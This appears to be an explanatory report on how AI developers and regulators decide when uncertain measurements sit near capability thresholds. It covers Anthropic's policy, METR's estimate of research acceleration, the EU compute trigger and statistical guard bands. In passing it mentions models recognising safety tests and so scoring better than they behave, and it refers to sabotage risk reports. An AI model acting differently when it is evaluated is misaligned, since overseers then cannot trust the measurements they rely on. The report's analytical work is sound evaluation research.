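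In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which included classifiers that block dangerous questions about biology and tighter security for the model's weights. It applied these safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model was over the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had not concluded that the model was over that threshold.

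Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy on 24 February and said in a post that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

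More precise scores on the quick tests would not have resolved the doubt about whether a model's correct answers to written test questions would enable somebody to make a weapon. That doubt is the same whether the model scores 95% plus or minus one point or plus or minus five.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research that applied at the time. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Less now depended on the determination, because Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

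Other companies have made similar choices. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High ability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google reported in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had passed an alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards.

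Applying safeguards when a test is inconclusive is sensible if the burden they impose is small compared with the harm they could prevent. The developer then doesn't need to know exactly how capable the model is. Safeguards do burden users, though. Anthropic's biology classifier, for example, blocked harmless questions at the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards manageable but warned that those for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. If so, a company can't rely on applying them whenever a test is inconclusive.

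Precaution also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to present to governments and rival companies, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Since the rewrite, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

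Anthropic's threshold for AI research had its first serious test in 2026. Under the current policy, a company-wide substitute for human researchers would meet it. So would a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the pace that it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
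- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

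The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company said it was less confident about this than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated from it that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

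No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", contained no decimals but was still too exact, because it would be just as true of 1.2. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

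### METR's estimate

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. Its team had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

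The part of the evidence that outsiders can see comes from a composite index of benchmark results. METR fitted a line to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores after it, and compared the slopes:

$$r = \frac{\text{index points gained per month after October 2025}}{\text{index points gained per month before}}$$

Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much *r* depends on the analysis.

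| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about difficulty. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If we nevertheless treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the pace had more than doubled, so we can't tell from the main analysis alone which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

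The estimate of 1.9 is the new pace of progress divided by an earlier baseline, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the new pace. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. The policy also requires a comparison with the *fastest* extended progress before AI helped much, and METR's baseline period may not have been the fastest. If the right baseline were 10% higher, the estimate would fall to 1.7.

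METR judged that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. The policy doesn't subtract the other 0.18, because the second condition requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration. The 80% could therefore be badly wrong without changing the decision, but a small error in the 1.9 could reverse it.

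METR based its overall judgement on more than the index, but most of the evidence it found informative is missing from the published version. METR says that Anthropic redacted this evidence to protect information that could help other developers go faster, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's assessment of how much the redacted evidence can support. METR accepts no payment for such work and kept control of its conclusions, which is some reassurance.

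Other people's reports of the result changed or left out its uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval. METR had only named values that would not have surprised its team, and gave no probability that the range contains the true value. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, opens with "around twice as quickly" and no range. Further down, it mentions that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks". That limit matters more than the exact figure because open-ended research may have sped up much less.

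Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She also argues that doubling the overall pace of progress would require researchers to work much faster. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a simple economic model where labour and computing matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to roughly 10 times because the easiest ideas run out sooner at a faster pace.

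Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match with her formula's result surprisingly good, while METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match deserves little weight, because her formula gives anything from 4 to 9 before the last adjustment if methods had to improve 2 or 3 times as fast. People in earlier studies also overestimated their speed-up, and Anthropic's staff could be doing the same.

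### The threshold Anthropic declared met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its prospectus had to describe the risks of its business. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

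In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it doesn't consider the model to have met the threshold and calls this assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the filing, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

There is a good case for acting on expectations. Benchmark scores reflect the pace of past research, so by the time they show that the pace has doubled, faster research has been under way for months. An expectation can also be more robust than a measurement near the threshold. If Anthropic has good grounds to think the pace will reach 3 times the baseline within a year, it matters little whether it is 1.9 or 2.1 times the baseline today.

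But outsiders can check an expectation only if they know what it is. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models. A company could use the same freedom to withhold a declaration because it expects a slowdown. Publishing even a rough forecast, such as "between 2 and 4 times the old pace by mid-2027", would let readers judge it later.

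The declaration also had milder consequences than it would have had under the first version of the policy, and it doesn't trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic plans to record and analyse all its critical development work, run ambitious security projects and test its models' alignment systematically. It must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. Its promise to delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety applies only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

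These milder consequences make it easier to act on doubtful evidence, because a mistaken declaration does little harm. They also protect the public less if the declaration is right.

### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act has a simpler trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is for these models.

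Developers can estimate the number from the design of the model. A common approximation for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 140 billion parameters that trains on 12 trillion tokens uses about 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it just over the line. Nobody has to judge what "significant help" means.

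Even this count has some error. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%, so the true figure behind a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could be as high as about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The count is still far more exact than any measurement of dangerous ability, and most models are not so close to the threshold.

Computing power is a limited measure of risk because it reflects what went into a model rather than what the model can do. Better methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years, well below the threshold. The count also excludes the tools and repeated attempts that raise a model's performance after training.

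Under the Act, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission can also change the threshold. The threshold therefore determines who has to do a risk assessment without determining the result, which is a reasonable use of a number that is easy to check but only loosely related to danger.

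### Perplexity as a limit on AI

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a more ambitious use of a single number. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

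Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each token, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Over a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

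Perplexity can be measured extremely precisely. Suppose the tokens' log probabilities have a standard deviation of 2, and the test text has 10 million independent tokens. The standard error of the average log probability is 2/√10,000,000, or about 0.0006, so the 95% interval for the perplexity extends only 0.12% either side. Tokens in the same document are related, which widens the interval, but a longer text would make up for it. The measurement also avoids grader mistakes and doesn't require sampling replies.

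To compare perplexities, companies would still have to agree on the text and the unit. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, with a natural logarithm of −2,000. If the first model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second splits it into 1,250, their perplexities are *e*² (about 7.4) and *e*^1.6 (about 5.0). The second model looks much better, although both predict the passage equally well. Measuring per character instead of per token would remove this difference.

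Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks instead of from predicting text.

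Earlier evidence supports the objection about capability. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's cyber tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00 with better elicitation. The model was the same, so its perplexity on a fixed text would have been the same. Perplexity also seems fairly easy to game. A developer could train a model to be slightly less sure of its predictions on ordinary prose, which would raise its perplexity without necessarily making it worse at finding software flaws.

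The objection about reinforcement learning is most serious when perplexity is used as a limit rather than a measurement. Companies that want stronger models would put their effort into whatever the limit doesn't count. Perplexity might then stay just within the limit while dangerous abilities kept growing, weakening the link between them that made perplexity attractive.

Perplexity does have an advantage over the count of operations in the AI Act, because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing. Companies could use it to decide when to test a model more thoroughly, much as the EU uses 10²⁵ operations. But if it were the only test of whether a model is too capable, it would have the same fault as the laboratory's result from 30,000 prompts and a bad grader, which was very precise but far from the truth.

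## How to decide and report when a measurement is near a threshold

Suppose a regulator sets a 5% limit on how often a model may give harmful help in reply to direct requests. A developer whose model exceeds the limit has to add a safeguard, such as a classifier that screens every conversation. The "97.3% safe" model failed on 8 of 300 prompts (2.67%), which is under the limit, but its true failure rate could be above 5%.

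Based on this test, the regulator might clear a model whose true rate is over 5%, which exposes the public to harm. Or it might demand a safeguard for a model whose true rate is under 5%, which costs the developer money and inconveniences users. For a test of a given size, reducing one risk increases the other, but a larger or better test can reduce both.

### Over the line, under it, or neither

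A claim that a model is under the limit depends only on the upper end of the interval, and a claim that it is over depends only on the lower end. The developer can therefore use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the relevant end and sets the bound 1.645 standard errors from the estimate instead of 1.96.

With 300 independent prompts, the one-sided Wilson bound puts the model's failure rate below 5% if the model fails at most 8 of them, and above 5% if it fails at least 22. A count from 9 to 21 is inconclusive. A developer who counted 15 failures could truthfully write that it had "found no evidence that the model exceeds the limit", but it would also have no evidence that the model was within the limit.

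The burden of proof affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. If the regulator has to prove that a model is over the limit, the developer gains by testing as little as possible, because a small test can rarely prove anything. If the developer has to prove that its model is under the limit, it gains by testing more. Twenty prompts without a failure would not be enough, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

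For dangerous abilities, the developer also needs evidence that better elicitation would not have raised the score much.

### Guard bands

Engineers have long had to decide whether a part or instrument meets a limit when they can't measure it perfectly. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished, describes the usual decision rules.

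The simplest decision rule is simple acceptance, in which an inspector passes anything whose measured value is within the limit. It is also called "shared risk" because the producer and the customer both bear the consequences of mistakes. If the measured value is almost exactly at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%, so the two sides usually agree on how uncertain the measurement may be. In one example from the OIML guide, two standard errors may be no more than a third of the permitted error. If a regulator applied this rule to a 5% failure limit, the developer would need about 680 independent prompts.

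An inspector can also use a guard band, a margin before the limit, so that measurement error does not hide a case that is over the limit. The band is commonly two standard errors wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, anything that passes then has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit. The guide calls this guarded acceptance.

Guarded rejection puts the margin on the other side of the limit. In the guide's example, police measure speed with a radar whose standard error is 2%, and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine. If the limit is 100 km/h, they should fine only drivers whose measured speed is about 107 km/h or more.

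The table applies the rules for acceptance to the 5% limit, assuming 300 independent prompts and a perfect grader.

| Rule | Most failures allowed | Chance of clearing a model that fails 2% of the time | Chance if it fails 4% | Chance if it fails 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 15 | almost 100% | 85% | 28% |
| Guard band of 1.645 standard errors | 8 | 85% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Guard band of 2 standard errors | 7 | 75% | 9% | 0.2% |

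Simple acceptance would clear more than a quarter of models that fail 6% of the time. The guard bands nearly eliminate this risk to the public, but they also hold back most models that fail 4% of the time, which is within the limit.

The guide illustrates the same trade-off with a factory that makes resistors, 10 in 100 of which are out of tolerance. After an inspection with a narrow guard band, the factory ships 84 of every 100, of which about one is faulty. It rejects the other 16, but 7 of those are good. The factory can calculate these numbers because it has measured a large sample of its output. A regulator has seen few AI models and doesn't know how many lie near the limit, so it has to judge each model mainly on its own test.

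AI tests also violate the guide's assumption that people have already corrected all the significant systematic errors they know of. A developer often knows that its grader misses harmful replies but doesn't know how many. A guard band based only on the standard error is then too narrow.

### Weighing the two mistakes

OIML leaves the width of the guard band to businesses and policymakers, because it depends on the consequences of each mistake. If they can roughly estimate how bad each mistake would be, they can calculate the best rule.

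The reasoning is the same as for a classifier's cut-off for blocking a message. Let *q* be the probability that the model is over the line, *c*₁ the cost of a needless safeguard and *c*₂ the cost of missing a crossing. Applying the safeguard has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c*₁, and leaving it out has an expected cost of *qc*₂, so applying it is cheaper when

$$q > \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}$$

If *c*₂ is 20 times *c*₁, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 5%.

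The formula also works in reverse, to show how much worse one mistake must be than the other to justify a decision rule. Simple acceptance makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. A guard band that leaves a 2.3% risk makes sense if missing a crossing is about 42 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard. The police who want to be 99.9% sure are treating a wrongful fine as about 1,000 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

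Nobody can put an exact figure on *c*₂, the harm from missing a crossing, for something like a biological attack, but the decision depends only on whether it is more than a certain multiple of the harm from acting needlessly. In METR's main analysis of progress at Anthropic, the chance that the pace had more than doubled was about 40%. At that probability, a safeguard is worth applying if missing the crossing would be more than 1.5 times as bad as acting needlessly.

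The next table gives the same calculation for the running example, using the Bayesian method for small tests. The second row assumes that the 300 prompts come from 60 templates and provide only as much information as 100 independent prompts. The third adds the specialists' judgement that the test understates the failure rate by 0 to 3 points.

| What the estimate allows for | Chance that the failure rate is over 5% | Apply the safeguard if a miss is worse by a factor of |
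|---|---|---|
| 300 independent prompts | 3% | 29 |
| Shared templates | 20% | 4 |
| Shared templates and the specialists' judgement | almost 50% | just over 1 |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless safeguard, the developer should omit the safeguard based on the first row but apply it based on the other two. Since the prompts do share templates, the developer should apply it.

The developer could also run more tests before deciding. Suppose the chance of being over the limit is 20% and a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. Without more tests, the best choice is to apply the safeguard, which has an expected cost of 0.8*c*₁. Even a perfect test couldn't save more than that, so further testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.8*c*₁.

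The cost rule wrongly treats all crossings of the limit as equally harmful. A model that fails 5.1% of the time is hardly more dangerous than one that fails 4.9%, even if the regulatory limit is 5%. The developer should therefore set *c*₂ to the average harm across the plausible rates above the limit. This average will be small if the rate is uncertain by a few tenths of a percentage point, but could be large if the grader might be missing half of all failures.

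### Fixing the rule before the test

The developer has at least three reasonable ways to calculate an upper bound from its 8 failures.

| Method | Upper bound | Below the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% interval, independent prompts | 5.2% | No |
| One-sided 95% bound, independent prompts | 4.7% | Yes |
| One-sided 95% bound, shared templates | 6.8% | No |

A developer who chose the method after seeing the result could pick the only one that clears the model. The first two methods differ only in convention, because the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the same as a one-sided 97.5% bound. The choice between the second and third depends on a fact about the prompts. If they share templates and the model tends to fail on several versions of the same template, 4.7% is too low.

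The developer could still argue about how strongly failures cluster within templates. If the 8 failures came from 8 different templates, clustering would hardly widen the interval and the model would pass. But 8 failures are too few to estimate the correlation well, so the developer should estimate it from earlier tests and state that estimate before running the new one.

The developer should also state how many times it will run the test. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing a test that allows at most 8 failures on 300 independent prompts. If the developer ran ten such tests and reported the best, the chance of passing would be 29%.

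Researchers in many fields prevent this by preregistration, or recording their methods before they collect data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July 2026, calls preregistration best practice for AI tests. The guide recommends that evaluators approve the experiments and even a draft of the report before they get access to the model.

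Preregistration still seems to be rare. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of 101,955 published results on 635 benchmarks. The database has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it is empty for every benchmark, though some evaluators may have registered their plans in places the database doesn't cover.

### What evaluators should report

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One part covers analysing and reporting results, and Princeton University researchers who sent NIST comments on the draft describe its advice on statistical uncertainty, sharing data and qualifying claims. NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages. With item-level results,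 a reader could check the clustering in the running example. NIST also warns that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally in an average. They also point out that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that a person supervises but too low for one that works alone. Aircraft makers already have to meet different reliability targets depending on the consequences of a failure, and the researchers suggest a similar approach for AI.

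In November, NIST published a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February. Many capability thresholds concern uplift, which is how much a system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

The international network asks evaluators to report results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals, the Bayesian equivalent. It also advises them to calculate in advance how many test items they need and to check automated graders against human judgements. Its guide is mainly about tests of ability. It leaves out safeguard tests, including tests of refusals, and does not cover how to interpret results, so it would be little help to a developer deciding whether 8 failures in 300 is acceptable.

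Some of the network's advice could make results less precise. The network recommends that evaluators use 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final test, so that they don't tune on the items they score. This precaution is sound, but it would leave the developer with 60 to 90 of its 300 prompts for the final test. With 60, the model would have to pass every one to be cleared at a 5% limit. The network adds that these shares are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more, so a developer near a threshold should write more prompts.

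STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, focuses more narrowly on tests of chemical and biological abilities. It recommends that companies describe what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. Explaining the effect on decisions is especially useful near a threshold, because readers can then see whether a different result would have changed the decision.

Reuel and colleagues try to fill gaps in reporting by combining existing records of models, benchmarks and test runs. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in their database, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the token limit or the temperature. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Where developers and outsiders had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings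 and developers supplied none.

Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues note that this comparison ignores sampling variation, so some differences on small tests may be due to chance. Some of the missing settings may also be in documents the database doesn't include.

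Their system shows readers what is missing but doesn't grade or reject any result. This makes developers more likely to cooperate, but a regulator would still need its own decision rule.

None of this guidance covers how to report a precise result from a doubtful test. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does so in its 2010 guidance to authors, which separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and the IPCC gives each term a range, such as 90% to 100% for "very likely". Confidence is a judgement of how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", and is unrelated to the 95% in a confidence interval.

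In IPCC terms, the developer could report that the failure rate is very likely below 7%, with low confidence because nobody has checked the grader. Readers would learn that the calculation gives a fairly clear answer but that they shouldn't rely on it much. Including the probability, as in "very likely (at least 90%)," would avoid the kind of confusion that "a fair chance" caused before the Bay of Pigs.

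The cost rule, however, requires a single probability that includes the doubts about the grader. The developer should therefore combine everything into one figure to make the decision, but list the parts separately in the report so that readers who disagree about the grader can redo the calculation.

### A model statement

The developer might report the following statement instead of "97.3% safe". Its rule has two conditions, so a large test isn't enough to clear the model if the grader is bad.

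> The model gave harmful help on 8 of 300 direct requests. The developer wrote 60 templates with five paraphrases each and collected one reply per prompt, at default settings. It estimates that the model fails on about 3% of such requests and, with 95% confidence, on fewer than 6.8%. This bound accounts for the choice of templates and the randomness of the model's replies, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between paraphrases, based on earlier tests. It does not account for grader errors, disguised requests or repeated attempts. Specialists judge that the grader catches between 60% and 100% of harmful replies, and that the model recognises up to 30% of the prompts as tests. Under the worst of these assumptions, the central estimate rises from 2.7% to 6.3%. Before the test, the developer promised to add a classifier unless both the 95% bound and the worst-case central estimate were below 5%. Neither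 is, so it has added the classifier. It will remove the classifier if the model fails on no more than 20 of 600 new requests, each from a different template, with specialists marking every reply.

Twenty failures in 600 prompts would give an upper bound of 4.8%. Specialists who read every reply should miss few harmful ones, so the main remaining doubt would be whether the model recognises the test. If it recognised 30% of the prompts, the central estimate would also be 4.8%. A model that really fails on 2.7% of these prompts would pass the new test nearly nine times out of ten. If the original grader had missed half the failures, the model would probably not pass.

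The statement is too long for a headline. Reuel and colleagues' system has a plain-language summary as well as a full research view, because policy specialists told them that people in their position have little time to piece together technical details. The developer could put a similar summary at the top: "The model gave harmful help on 8 of 300 direct requests. Its true failure rate may be above the 5% limit, so we have added a safeguard." A journalist who copied only the first sentence would still give readers an accurate figure.

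### Cost, gaming and enforcement

Developers could object that guard bands penalise acceptable models. With 300 prompts and the narrower guard band, a model that fails 4% of the time has only a 15% chance of being cleared. With 3,000 independent prompts, the chance is 84%. A large company can afford that many simple prompts, but a small one may not be able to, and expert-written biology tests are expensive for anyone. A regulator could reduce the cost by maintaining a shared pool of prompts.

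A regulator can also add a safety margin twice without noticing. If it thinks a failure rate of 8% would be tolerable but sets the limit at 5% to be safe, a guard band adds a second margin. The regulator should set the limit as if measurements were perfect and use the guard band to account for measurement error.

Developers can game a margin in several ways. A developer that estimates *c*₁ and *c*₂ itself can justify almost any cut-off, so the regulator should set their ratio. A margin measured in standard errors usefully encourages larger tests, but a developer could meet it with little effort by adding thousands of paraphrases and counting them as independent. It could also run a huge test with a lenient grader, which would shrink the guard band to almost nothing without reducing the grader's bias. The regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum margin for systematic error that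 doesn't shrink as the test grows.

The cost rule can be used to make a decision at any probability, even one based on poor evidence, so careful treatment of uncertainty doesn't have to lead to endless testing. A developer with an inconclusive test result can apply the safeguard now, set a date for a new test, and remove the safeguard if the new result is good enough.

This works less well when a miss would be catastrophic. If *c*₂ is 1,000 times *c*₁, the cut-off is 0.1%, and hardly any test of a capable model could show that the risk of a crossing is below that. The developer would have to apply the safeguard to nearly every capable model, whatever the test result. That may be right if the safeguard is a classifier that occasionally blocks a harmless question. If the safeguard is a halt to development, *c*₁ is much larger and the cut-off is higher, so test results can affect the decision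 again.

Rules that rely on judgement are also hard to enforce. Two honest specialists could disagree about how many failures a grader misses, and it would be hard to show in court that a developer's estimate was unreasonable. A regulator could avoid this by doing the statistics once, when it writes the rule, so that inspectors only have to count failures. For example, a model might pass if it fails on no more than 8 of 300 prompts. The regulator would draw the prompts from a secret pool, each from a different template, and its own specialists would mark the replies.

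A fixed count is arbitrary at the threshold, since 8 failures is a pass and 9 is not. The regulator can make this more acceptable by matching the penalty to the strength of the evidence. At 9 failures, the developer might only have to add a safeguard. To impose a fine, the regulator could require the same 99.9% certainty as the traffic police, which would take at least 27 failures.

A regulator can enforce the decision procedure when a threshold, such as "significant help" to somebody building a weapon, can't be measured by counting. It can check that the company published its decision rule before the test, reported the uncertainty and its judgment of the biases, and then followed the rule.
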